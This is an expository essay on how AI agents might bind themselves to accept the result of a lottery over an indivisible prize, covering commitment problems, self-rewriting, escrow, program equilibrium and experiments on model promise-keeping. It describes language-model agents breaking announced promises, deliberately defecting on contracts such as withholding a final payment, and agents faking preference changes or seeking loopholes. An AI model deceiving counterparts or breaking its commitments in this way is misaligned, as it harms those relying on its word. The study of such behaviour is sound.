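# Binding AI agents to the result of a lottery: self-modification, escrow, smart contracts and joint successors

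## Why the loser of a lottery may still fight

Two parties sometimes dispute an indivisible stake, which only one of them can have, such as sole control of a site or a computer system. They can fight for it or agree to a lottery settlement, in which a random draw with agreed odds gives one side the whole prize. The draw uses almost no resources, while a fight destroys part of the prize, so each side can expect to do better from the lottery. After the draw, however, the losing side has nothing and may still be able to fight. Refusing to accept the result, by attacking or by withholding the prize, is called defection after the draw.

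*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) set out this difficulty for states. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, introduced the lottery into writing on AI. Conflict between very capable AI systems could destroy far more than conflict between weaker parties. Such systems might also be able to bind themselves in ways that states can't, by altering their own programs, building successors or letting a rival inspect how they work.

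In this literature, an AI agent is a system that picks its actions by their expected consequences for its goals. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) treats such agents as expected utility maximizers, which assign a number to every outcome, weight the numbers by probability and take the action with the highest total. The 2020 agenda is mostly about the same kind of system, powerful and general in its abilities, though Clifton warns that systems with humans in the loop, or systems produced by evolution-like training, may follow rules of thumb that no utility function captures well. The calculations below assume a utility maximizer. A system that follows rules of thumb might concede a lost draw out of habit, or fight over one when conceding would serve its goals better.

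### The bargaining view of war

The lottery comes from a theory that treats war as failed bargaining. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) models war as a costly lottery and asks why anyone would choose to fight. Suppose two people can split $100 as they like, or each can pay $20 to go to war with an even chance of taking it all. War is then worth $30 to each of them, so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off. If rational parties still fight, something must have kept them from agreeing on such a split. Fearon proposes two main obstacles: private information, which gives each side a reason to bluff about its strength, and the inability to commit to a deal.

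Indivisible stakes seemed to be a third explanation for war. If the prize can't be divided, there may be no possible settlement that both sides prefer to war. Fearon accepted the logic but doubted that it explains many wars, because parties can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, and they can also take turns or draw lots. In his example, Mafia families seem to have avoided internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

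### Powell's argument

Powell calculated what the lottery is worth to each side and drew a stronger conclusion from it. Suppose the prize is worth 1 to each side, A wins a war with probability p, B wins with probability 1 − p, and fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. If the two sides instead agree to a lottery that gives the prize to A with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p, the agreement is worth p to A and 1 − p to B. Both prefer it to war because each has the same chance of winning and none of the prize is destroyed.

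Powell shows that the same result holds however complicated the fight is, provided that both sides know everything relevant about it. The outcome still depends only on each side's probability of prevailing and the share of the prize that the fighting destroys if that side prevails. Both sides would always prefer a lottery that has the same probabilities and destroys nothing. This is true even if they like risk, since the lottery offers them the same gamble without the destruction. There is therefore always an agreement that both sides prefer to war, but they may be unable to commit to it. For this reason, Powell treats indivisibility as a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war.

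If p = 0.6 and d = 0.3, war is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to A and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to B. A lottery with the same odds is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. A therefore gains 0.18 and B gains 0.12, which add up to the 0.3 that war would have destroyed. Any other lottery that gives A more than a 42% and less than a 72% chance of winning also leaves both sides better off than fighting.

These are expected values before the draw. The position afterwards is different:

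| Outcome | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| War, with no lottery | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Lottery, before the draw | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A wins the draw and B concedes | 1 | 0 |
| A wins the draw and B fights | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| B wins the draw and A concedes | 0 | 1 |
| B wins the draw and A fights | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Conceding gives the loser 0, while fighting gives 0.28 if the loser is B and 0.42 if it is A. Whoever loses therefore has a reason to fight, and both sides can work this out before they agree to anything. If nothing binds the loser to the result, the draw leads to war whichever side loses, so the agreement is worth 0.42 to A and 0.28 to B, the same as they had without it.

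Changing the odds of the lottery changes who is likely to lose, but not what the loser can get by fighting. If the prize is divisible, the sides can instead split it in proportion to their military strength. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, point out that when neither side gains by striking first, this division enforces itself, because each side prefers its share to war. With the numbers above, A would hold 0.6 and could get 0.42 by fighting, and B would hold 0.4 and could get 0.28. The lottery has the same expected values as that division, but after the draw the loser holds nothing and can do better by fighting.

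Making war more destructive does not generally solve the problem. In Powell's model, war destroys a fraction of the prize, so the loser can expect to gain something by fighting unless it has no chance of winning or the war destroys everything. In Clifton's model, each side instead loses a fixed amount by fighting, which can exceed what it expects to win. A loser in that position would concede without any enforcement, but it would also have conceded before the draw, so its opponent would have had no reason to offer it a lottery. A side that could credibly threaten war before the draw can still do so afterwards, unless something has changed in between.

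### The compliance condition

What has to change can be put in one inequality. Let k be what the loser keeps by conceding, f what it forfeits by defecting, and q its chance of winning a fight that starts after the draw. The loser does at least as well by conceding when

k + f ≥ q(1 − d).

This is the compliance condition. In the bare lottery, k and f are both zero, and the condition fails. If the draw doesn't change the balance of strength, q is 0.4 for B and 0.6 for A, so B must have at least 0.28 at risk and A at least 0.42. Both must put these amounts at risk before the draw, since neither knows who will lose. The stronger side has to pledge more, even though it is also more likely to win. The two minimum pledges total 0.7, which is all that would remain of the prize after a war.

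The loser must forfeit its pledge whenever it fights, even if it wins. If it could recover the pledge by winning, it would lose the pledge only when defeated, and the pledge needed to deter it would rise to q(1 − d)/(1 − q). This is about 0.47 for B, but 1.05 for A, more than the prize is worth. A pledge that can be recovered by fighting is therefore a poor one, especially for the stronger side.

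A loser might also keep something by conceding, if the winner owes it a consolation payment. That raises k, but the winner could break its promise to pay, so the payment needs its own guarantee. Damage to reputation counts toward f. It can matter a good deal between parties that expect to deal with each other again, and very little if the prize would put its holder beyond retaliation.

The chance q may differ from the chance p used to set the odds. Baliga and Sjöström describe a case in which occupying contested ground raises a side's probability of victory by some amount θ. Suppose θ is 0.1. If A wins the draw and moves in before B decides whether to fight, B's chance drops from 0.4 to 0.3, and the amount it must have at risk drops from 0.28 to 0.21. If B was in possession all along and gets the same advantage, its chance is 0.5 and the amount is 0.35. Whether the loser will comply therefore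 depends partly on who holds the prize during the draw.

Powell compares the lottery with binding arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute can save the cost of a lawsuit by going to an arbitrator, and both will want to if their chances there are about the same as in court. But if the losing firm can still go to court or ignore the award, arbitration has little to offer. States face similar incentives, but they lack the enforcement that firms have. A legal system backs the arbitrator and can seize a firm's assets, which makes f large at little cost to the parties, while states have no such authority above them. Whether AI agents would have one depends on who runs them and on how much those people can still control. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report, warns that assurances about the everyday conduct of AI agents may not carry over to high-stakes situations, where the pressure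 to defect could be extreme.

### The lottery in writing on AI

In the 2020 agenda, Clifton describes a technical form of the lottery, which he calls simulated conflict. Two countries dispute a territory, and both trust a war simulator in which one of them wins some percentage of the runs. They run it once, give the territory to the winner and avoid the losses of a real war. Based on this example, Clifton sets aside indivisibility as an explanation for conflict and turns to credibility and incomplete information.

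The example explains how to set the odds better than it explains why the loser would respect them. Its payoff table gives each side two moves, to surrender or to take part in the simulated fight, and the game ends with the lottery draw. The table assumes compliance because it gives the loser no later move in which to start a real war. The proposal therefore relies entirely on the agenda's separate discussion of credible commitment.

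Clifton and colleagues imagine two countries that both want an indivisible holy site and consider allocating it by lottery. Once a winner is drawn, the loser has no reason to concede unless some commitment to honour the outcome is already in place. They list this case under the inability to commit, along with the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would gain from a binding promise to cooperate, but each does better by breaking a promise that isn't binding. Their fuller classification has a separate entry for indivisible stakes where the parties cannot randomize. Agents in a dispute over something indivisible therefore need to be able both to draw lots and to be bound by the result.

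Clifton and colleagues cite a theorem by Kalai and others (2010) about games in which everyone has full information. If the players can act on a shared random signal and make conditional commitments, which take effect only when the other side has made a matching one, they can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. A lottery over an indivisible prize is such an outcome. However, the theorem assumes that players can commit and does not explain how agents would gain that ability. Agreeing on the odds, p, may also require a commitment, because an agent may want the other to promise not to exploit what it learns before revealing its own strength.

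Only some later writing addresses Powell's objection. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, argues that commitment problems make a pre-emptive war over advanced AI more likely. Yet it mentions drawing lots as a way round indivisibility without asking why the loser would comply. Baliga and Sjöström restate the objection in their survey and add that pride or ideology can rule out a coin toss from the start, in which case better enforcement would not help.

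*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) considers a broader version of the problem, in which the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise come to dominate. The deal depends on that uncertainty, because a country that becomes confident it could take most of the resources has a strong reason to defect. Here the side that chance has favoured is tempted to break the agreement, whereas in a lottery it is the loser. In both cases, the bargain looks good beforehand but bad to one party once the outcome is known. Forethought suggests using AI systems that enforce the terms even against the party that built them. For deals between individuals, it suggests outside arbitration and escrow.

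### Four ways to change the condition

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) summarizes the literature as describing two kinds of commitment device: those that restrict what an agent can do and those that penalize it for breaking its word. In the compliance condition, a restriction lowers q and a penalty raises f. AI agents might also change the values they use to judge the outcome, which states can hardly do.

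Pre-draw rewriting is a change of this last kind, in which an agent alters its own values or decision procedure before the draw so that it will accept a loss. If B comes to value losing and honouring the result at 0.28 or more, k is large enough for it to concede. B could also come to care less about a prize taken by force, which would shrink the right-hand side.

Escrow places an asset with a custodian, who releases it under agreed conditions. Escrowing collateral, which the owner loses by defecting, raises f, while escrowing weapons or other means of fighting lowers q.

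A smart contract is a program that holds assets and moves them by fixed rules. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. It can raise f by taking the loser's collateral without waiting for a custodian to decide. If it also holds the prize, it can lower q, because defeating the winner may not be enough to get the prize out.

A joint successor is a new AI system that the disputing agents build together and hand control to. It affects q because, if the handover is complete before the draw, the loser no longer commands the forces it would have fought with.

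## Rewriting an agent's preferences so that it accepts a loss

Rewriting an agent's preferences before the draw has to outweigh what the agent could gain by fighting if it loses. In the running example, that gain is 0.28 for B and 0.42 for A. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a post about how advanced AIs might negotiate, counts changes to an agent's values, changes to its decision theory and delegation to a successor all as commitments. It helps to take these separately because they leave a losing agent in quite different states.

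### Four kinds of rewriting

The simplest change subtracts a penalty c from the agent's utility in any outcome where it has defected after the draw, and leaves the rest of its utility function unchanged. A losing agent still wants the prize and knows what it could gain by fighting, but fighting is now worth q(1 − d) − c, which is no better than conceding once c reaches 0.28 for B or 0.42 for A. The penalty has the same effect as f in the compliance condition, except that nobody has to hold or seize any property. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) mentions a similar trade, in which criminal systems accept "law-abiding terms in their utilities" to avoid incarceration.

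A larger penalty allows for surprises. If B later found that it had a 70% chance of winning a war, it would need a penalty of 0.49 rather than 0.28. However, a very large penalty distorts other decisions, even though an agent that never defects never incurs it. Suppose c is 100 and some harmless action has a 1% chance of counting as defection. The expected penalty for that action is 1, as much as the whole prize is worth. Such an agent might not even defend itself against a third party, because doing so could damage the winner's property.

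Alternatively, an agent can make its goals depend on the draw, so that it values the prize at 1 if it wins and at some lower amount v if it loses. If B loses the draw, fighting is then worth 0.28v to it. If v is zero, B has nothing to gain by fighting and concedes even without a penalty. Lowering v only partway isn't enough, because at 0.1, for example, B still expects 0.028 from fighting and nothing from conceding.

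This is harder when the prize has many uses, because an agent that no longer wants a computer system for its own sake may still want the computing power for its remaining goals. The change has to cover those uses too, or else make the agent value an honoured loss at 0.28 or more. But if it made B value an honoured loss at 1, B wouldn't care who won and would have no reason to guard the draw against cheating.

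An agent can also keep its values and change its decision procedure. An ordinary utility maximizer compares its options again at every step. An agent that uses resolute choice, a term from the philosopher Edward McClennen, picks the best plan at the start and carries it out even if another action later looks better. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), has the agent follow the policy that looked best before it received its latest information. Under either procedure, if B loses the lottery, it still wants the prize and calculates that fighting is worth 0.28, but it concedes.

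Strictly speaking, such an agent does not meet the compliance condition, since k and f are still zero. It compares whole plans before the draw, when agreeing to the lottery and conceding any loss is worth 0.40 to B and 0.60 to A, instead of comparing the amounts in that condition after the draw. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* notes an argument that updateless agents don't need commitments in the usual sense, but it treats the resolution to become updateless as itself a commitment. That seems right for the lottery, because an agent that became updateless only after losing would start from the knowledge that it had lost, and its best policy might then be to fight.

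Delegation does not change the agent's values or decision procedure. Before the draw, B gives control of its forces to a subagent, a simpler program with fixed instructions to stand down and surrender the site if B loses. After a loss B would still like to fight, but the subagent controls the forces and follows its instructions. This lowers q, B's chance of winning with whatever it has kept. If B could still win 10% of the time, by using hidden reserves or retaking control of the subagent, fighting would be worth 0.07 to it, so B would also need a penalty of at least 0.07. An agent can also combine delegation with a new decision procedure by handing its decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory.

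### Goal preservation

An agent deciding whether to rewrite itself uses its current values to judge the result. If we set aside who rewrites first and how each side checks the other's change, binding both sides raises A's expected value from 0.42 to 0.60 and B's from 0.28 to 0.40. Each agent therefore has reason to accept the change under its current utility function, even though the change may lead it to give up the prize.

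This seems to conflict with Omohundro's (2008) well-known claim, in *The Basic AI Drives*, that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. His reasoning is that an agent whose goals change will stop working towards its present ones, so those goals are less likely to be achieved. But this argument depends on the consequences of the change, and in the lottery B's present goals are better served if a future B is unwilling to fight over a loss.

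Miller and Yampolskiy make the general case for such exceptions in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, arguing that an artificial general intelligence might have an instrumental reason to modify its utility function so that it could cooperate, bargain and promise more effectively. Other agents would have to be able to observe at least part of the function, since a secret change would not influence them. The same ability would help the system make threats. For example, an agent that can change its preferences to accept a lost draw might also be able to make itself unwilling to back down before the draw is held.

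Whether an agent sees the benefit of binding itself depends on how it evaluates its future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt and others, 2016) compares three designs. A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have then, so it does best by adopting one that gives every outcome the highest score, including losing the draw. An ignorant agent overlooks how a modification would affect its later actions, so it may or may not modify itself and has no particular reason to bind itself. A realistic agent predicts how the modification will change its behaviour and scores the result with its present utility function. The paper concludes that self-modification is harmless only for the realistic agent.

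A realistic agent is also the only one of these that would rewrite itself for the sake of the lottery. The theorem about ignorant agents assumes that utility does not depend on the modifications themselves. That assumption is reasonable for an agent acting alone, but a rival who can inspect B may offer a lottery if B has bound itself and go to war otherwise. A modification with no other benefit can therefore be worth 0.12 to B.

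### The toxin puzzle and resolute choice

None of this would be necessary if B could form a firm intention to concede. Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) gives a reason to doubt that it could. In the puzzle, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make them ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the billionaire pays before the time comes to drink, whether or not the person goes on to drink it. By the afternoon, the person has no reason to drink. Anyone who thinks about the offer can foresee this at midnight, and Kavka argues that they therefore can't form the intention.

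B faces much the same problem as the subject of Kavka's toxin puzzle. B benefits from its willingness to concede when A agrees to the lottery, but if B then loses, conceding only leaves it worse off. Kavka doesn't let his subject arrange outside incentives to drink the toxin or hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, but an AI agent might be able to do something similar. It could add a penalty for refusing to concede to its utility function, which would resemble the incentive, or adopt a new decision procedure, which would resemble the hypnotist's work. Because the puzzle shows how hard it is to rely on intention alone, an agent that can rewrite itself has a reason to do so.

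McClennen thought that a rational agent could do without such devices. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he distinguished myopic, sophisticated and resolute choosers. A myopic B would agree to the lottery in good faith and then fight if it lost. A sophisticated B would foresee that it would fight, give up on the lottery and settle for the 0.28 it expects from war. A resolute B would agree and concede if it lost, which gives it an expected 0.40. McClennen argued for resolute choice on the ground that the sophisticated agent does worse by its own standards, despite having the same values and opportunities.

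David Gauthier had reached a similar position in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He distinguished straightforward maximizers, which take the best available action at each point, from constrained maximizers, which keep mutually beneficial agreements with those they expect to keep them too. He argued that it is rational to become a constrained maximizer, because others will exclude straightforward maximizers from such agreements. This argument works only if people can tell the two apart at least some of the time.

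An agent would do better to fake a change in its preferences than to make one if others can't tell the difference. Suppose that A will honour the lottery's result but B secretly plans to fight if it loses. B has a 40% chance of getting the whole prize and a 60% chance of a war worth 0.28 to it, for an expected value of 0.568. If it were honest, it would expect only 0.40. Now suppose that A detects the plan with probability r and goes to war instead of drawing lots. B's expected value falls to 0.568 − 0.288r, so cheating is worse for B than honesty when A's chance of detecting it exceeds about 58%. If A is dishonest and B is honest, cheating is worse for A when B's chance of detecting it exceeds about 48%.

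Critics have also questioned whether acting on a disposition is rational just because the disposition is good to have. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man who takes a drug that makes him irrational, so that an armed robber can't influence him with threats. Taking the drug is rational, but this doesn't make what he does under its influence rational. By the same reasoning, B could be right to rewrite itself and still act irrationally when it concedes. This may not matter to a builder who only needs B to concede, but it matters for predicting how agents will act if nobody has rewritten them. On Gauthier and McClennen's view, a sufficiently rational agent will honour the draw anyway, while on Parfit's it will fight the result.

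Gauthier later narrowed his position in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), holding that an agent should carry out a plan only if it will then be better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Someone who drinks the toxin passes this test, being a million dollars richer and briefly ill. B fails it after losing the lottery, because conceding leaves it with nothing, while without the agreement it would have expected 0.28 from war. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Michael Bratman asks whether the agent would later regret abandoning its plan, and reaches a similar answer for the loser. People often regret giving in to temptation, but someone who took the million and didn't drink the toxin would have no such regret, and neither would a loser that fought and won. An agent built to honour a lottery therefore needs a rule that judges the plan by its value before the draw,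 as updateless decision theory does.

### How a rewritten agent can still defect

A penalty deters only the actions its definition covers. If B's new utility function penalizes "attacking the winner", B could still respond to a loss by delaying the handover, disabling the site's power supply or arming a third party. B will use any loophole that is worth more to it than conceding, because it still wants the prize. Draw-dependent goals are safer in this respect, since an agent that has lost all interest in the prize has no reason to look for loopholes.

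*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) formally treats a contract as a test that any course of events either passes or fails. A party complies if its behaviour passes with high probability. Such a contract can be incomplete because it allows several kinds of behaviour without settling which one the parties intended, or because it demands something that turns out to be impossible. A penalty written from the contract has the same gaps, and no penalty can make an agent do what it cannot. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies language-model agents that promise things beyond the abilities their deployment gives them. For example, B might sincerely promise to hand over a system and then find that it lacks the necessary access.

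The agent may also accept a rigged result. If B's penalty applies whenever it resists the announced result, B will concede even if A rigged the draw. If the draw is rigged against B with probability s, the agreement is worth 0.40(1 − s) to B, which is less than the 0.28 from war when s is above 30%. The limit is the same for A, and in general it equals d, the share of the prize that war would destroy.

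The obvious remedy is to apply the penalty only if the draw was fair, but a losing agent will rarely be certain that it was, and its doubts weaken the penalty. With a penalty of 0.35, B would fight whenever it thought the chance of a fair draw was below 80%. With a penalty of 1, it would fight only below 28%. If the penalty is too small, B may reject a fair draw over modest doubts, and if it is too large, B may concede to a cheat.

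Finally, an agent that has rewritten itself once might do so again, but goal preservation helps prevent this. If B loses and considers deleting the penalty and then attacking, it scores this plan with its current utility function, which still treats the attack as defection, so it gains nothing from the deletion. This works only if the penalty also covers attacks by B's later versions, copies and proxies. Otherwise, B can build another program to do the fighting. Likewise, an agent that has stopped wanting the prize has no reason to restore its old desire. A resolute agent is stable as long as its plan includes keeping the procedure. Delegation has no such protection, because B still wants the prize and would gain by retaking control.

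The nearest existing technique to rewriting an agent's preferences is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on examples of the behaviour they want. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) applies it to the preferences of language-model agents, and examines those preferences in simple games of trust and cooperation. Whoever controls the model can undo the change by fine-tuning it again, so the change binds the agent only while its operator leaves it in place.

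### Experiments on promises without enforcement

Several recent experiments suggest how language-model agents behave before anyone rewrites their preferences. None includes a lottery over an indivisible prize, but some put an agent in the loser's position, where keeping its word only makes it worse off. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) used trust games, in which one player sends points and the other decides how many to return. Purely selfish players would send and return nothing in a single round. In repeated games, the models repaid trust quite differently from people. This evidence is indirect because the receivers had not promised to return anything.

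In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep explicit promises. They gave nine models the rules of a one-shot game, told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, and asked for its actual move. Across six games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models broke their word 72.9% of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense, as it would for a loser that starts a war.

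These figures probably overstate how readily the models would break a promise of their own. The experimenters assigned the announcements and told the models to maximize their payout. A judge model found little or no awareness of promise-breaking in most of the written reasoning. Many of the models may have treated the announcement as a detail of the game rather than a commitment they had made.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which the agents made their own announcements. In each of ten rounds, five agents planned privately, announced their moves and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6% of its announcements in a game about whether to visit a bar that might be crowded. Where breaches were most common, more than 90% of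 them already appeared in the agents' private plans. Not all breaches were selfish. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents announced expensive orders and then chose cheap ones, which left the whole group better off.

The same model could thus be reliable in one game and unreliable in another, so honest dealing elsewhere is weak evidence of how an agent would respond to losing a lottery. When the experimenters mixed models, some treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Two agents from different developers might similarly differ over whether an agreement to accept a lottery's result is binding.

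Parties can look much more cooperative when they will meet again. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in *Playing Against the Machine*, most of them against GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. The model cooperated at the start of at least nine in ten games and rarely defected first. But its partner could retaliate in later rounds, so its cooperation is weak evidence of how it would behave in a dispute where the winner takes everything at once.

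Sajja and Zimmermann's experiment comes closest to the loser's position. In their simulation, ContractSim, a customer and a supplier carry out a catering contract over eleven weeks, with no court or escrow to enforce it. They told Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol to maximize utility and paired them with programmed partners that complied until the model broke the contract. The models defected in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The highest rate was for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer, which typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the goods. By then it had received the benefit of the agreement and had only its own obligation left, like a loser after the draw.

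Breaches remained common when Sajja and Zimmermann made the contracts easier to satisfy, so difficulty doesn't explain them. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6% of customer defections as deliberate. Defection fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when the prompt forbade the models to defect first or told them that they would deal with the same partner again. The models also earned less, and as suppliers they did substantially worse than a program designed to comply. The prohibition is a mild version of pre-draw rewriting, since it changes what the agent tries to do without adding an outside penalty. It lasts only as long as the operator keeps it in the prompt, and an operator whose agent has just lost the draw would have a reason to remove it.

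## The order in which agents agree, rewrite themselves and draw

A lottery settlement that relies on rewriting takes five steps:

1. The agents agree on the odds.
2. Each rewrites itself so that it will accept a loss.
3. Each verifies the other's rewriting.
4. They hold the draw.
5. The loser hands over the prize or gives up its claim to it.

The order matters because an agent's incentives change between steps. Before the draw, B does 0.12 better if both sides bind themselves than if they go to war. Once B has lost, rewriting itself would mean giving up the 0.28 it could get by fighting, so it will refuse.

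An agent that rewrites itself before the odds are fixed can weaken its bargaining position. Suppose war is worth 0.28 to B, and B makes itself value an honoured loss at the same amount, which is just enough for it to concede. A lottery that gives B a chance x of winning is now worth x + 0.28(1 − x) to it, which is more than war however small x is. A can offer a 1% chance and B will accept, although by its original values the offer is worth only 0.01. If B makes itself unwilling to fight over the site at all, A can take it without offering a lottery. A penalty that applies only when B defects after an agreed draw is safer, because B can still get 0.28 by fighting at the start and so will refuse any lottery that gives it less than a 28% chance.

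Verification has to come between the rewriting and the draw. If the agents leave it until after the draw, the winner may find out too late that the loser never changed. A long gap between the check and the draw would also give an agent time to undo the change.

The handover should follow soon after the draw. While the loser still holds the site, possession may improve its chance of winning a war, so deterring it from fighting takes a larger penalty. A loser that kept the site for months could also use the time to arm.

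### When only one side binds itself

Suppose that the draw goes ahead when only B has rewritten itself. A wins 60% of the time and gets the whole prize, because B concedes. The other 40% of the time A loses and fights, which is worth 0.42 to A and 0.28 to B. A therefore expects 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.768, while B expects 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.112. B would have done better to fight at the start. The table gives A's expected value and then B's in each case:

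| | B binds itself | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A binds itself | 0.600, 0.400 | 0.252, 0.568 |
| A does not | 0.768, 0.112 | 0.420, 0.280 |

The rewriting step is a prisoner's dilemma because both agents prefer the lottery to war, but each does better by leaving itself unchanged, whatever the other does.

The table assumes that the draw goes ahead whether or not A has rewritten itself. If B can see that A has not changed, it can call off the draw and fight for its 0.28, as long as its own rewriting takes effect only after an agreed draw. With quick and reliable verification, B could safely go first. Going first is a serious risk when verification may fail, or when B's rewriting weakens B immediately.

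A conditional commitment deals with this more directly, because B's rewriting takes effect only if A has made a matching commitment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that a conditional promise to cooperate can solve the prisoner's dilemma, while an unconditional one does not. As an example of a conditional commitment, it cites a plan under which US states commit their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same.

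### Programs that read each other

Conditional commitments can easily be circular. If two agents each promise to do whatever the other does, the promises don't determine whether both cooperate or both defect. Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, introduced in 2004, is one way to avoid this. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

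The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. A and B could each submit a program that rewrites its owner only if the other program is identical. If both do, A expects 0.60. If A submits anything else, B's program leaves B unchanged, and A can expect at most 0.42.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that this equilibrium is fragile because AI systems built for different purposes may have very different code. Two later designs tolerate such differences. One simulates the other program and copies its action, except that 1% of the time it cooperates without running a simulation. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating, and every program earlier in the chain copies that action. *Characterising Simulation-Based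 Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that the simulations can multiply when there are more than two players. A dispute among three agents therefore needs a more careful design.

In the other design, a program called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof up to a certain length that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) gives other cases in which programs unexpectedly cooperate or defect, even though each can read the other in full.

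The outcome depends on what such a program does when it finds no proof. CupodBot reverses the rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that when CupodBot meets DupocBot, CupodBot always cooperates and DupocBot always defects. So if B rewrote itself whenever it lacked proof that A was cheating, it could end up with 0.112, as in the one-sided case.

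Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with only partial information about each other. They had eight hand-written programs play the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperating only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When a program had to be 80% confident, full cooperation was possible in equilibrium if its information removed 48% of the uncertainty about its opponent's identity, but not if it removed 47%. When a program had to be certain, full cooperation required complete information. The exact thresholds depend on the programs and payoffs, but the results suggest that a small loss of information can end cooperation.

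The same paper shows more generally that if both players can change what they do without changing what the other sees, the only outcomes of pure-strategy program equilibria are the pure equilibria of the original game. For A and B, the only such outcome is that neither binds itself.

### The commitment folk theorem

The equilibria in Tennenholtz's model can also give players less than they would get from a shared lottery. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two players either fight for a prize or relinquish it. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. When the players randomize separately, they sometimes both fight or both relinquish, so the best equal result they can reach is an average of 3.125 each. By tossing one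 coin to decide who relinquishes, they could average 5 each. Kalai and colleagues find the same limit of 3.125 for Tennenholtz's equilibria in a closely related game.

The theorem builds this joint randomization into the commitments. Each player chooses a commitment device, which selects an action based on the other player's device. This avoids the circularity because the devices respond to each other rather than to each other's actions. Kalai and colleagues prove that in any finite two-player game, such devices can support in equilibrium every feasible payoff that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Either player can still decline and play the original game.

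In the proof, each player submits a description of a joint lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part and use what is left to pick the outcome. Suppose A and B both submit a lottery that gives A the site whenever the result is below 0.6. If A's number is 0.85 and B's is 0.40, the sum is 1.25, which leaves 0.25, so A gets the site. As long as either side picks its number evenly at random and the other can't see it in advance, neither can shift the odds. If the descriptions differ, both fall back on fighting, and A expects 0.42.

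For a single indivisible item, Kalai and colleagues suggest a simpler contract. Each player puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. One player gets the item if the numbers match, and the other gets it if they don't. A player that picks its number at random has an even chance of getting the item whatever the other does, and neither needs a mediator to flip a coin.

In this model the agents bind themselves, draw and carry out the result all at once. The loser has no later chance to fight, because its device has already acted for it. Real agents would have to take these steps over time, and each might see only part of the other's commitment. Kalai and colleagues leave such commitments to future work, including ones that restrict a player's choices without settling them completely.

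The theorem also does not determine the odds, since any lottery that gives A between a 42% and a 72% chance can be an equilibrium. If the agents submit different lotteries, they fight. Kalai and colleagues expect that even non-binding talk beforehand would usually lead the parties to the same contract, which is a good reason to agree on the odds first. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theorem to players with private information, which each can disclose on condition that the other makes certain commitments.

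### Language models as readers of commitments

Language models can read programs written in ordinary code and strategies written in plain English. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84.2% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models made more mistakes about programs that used randomness.

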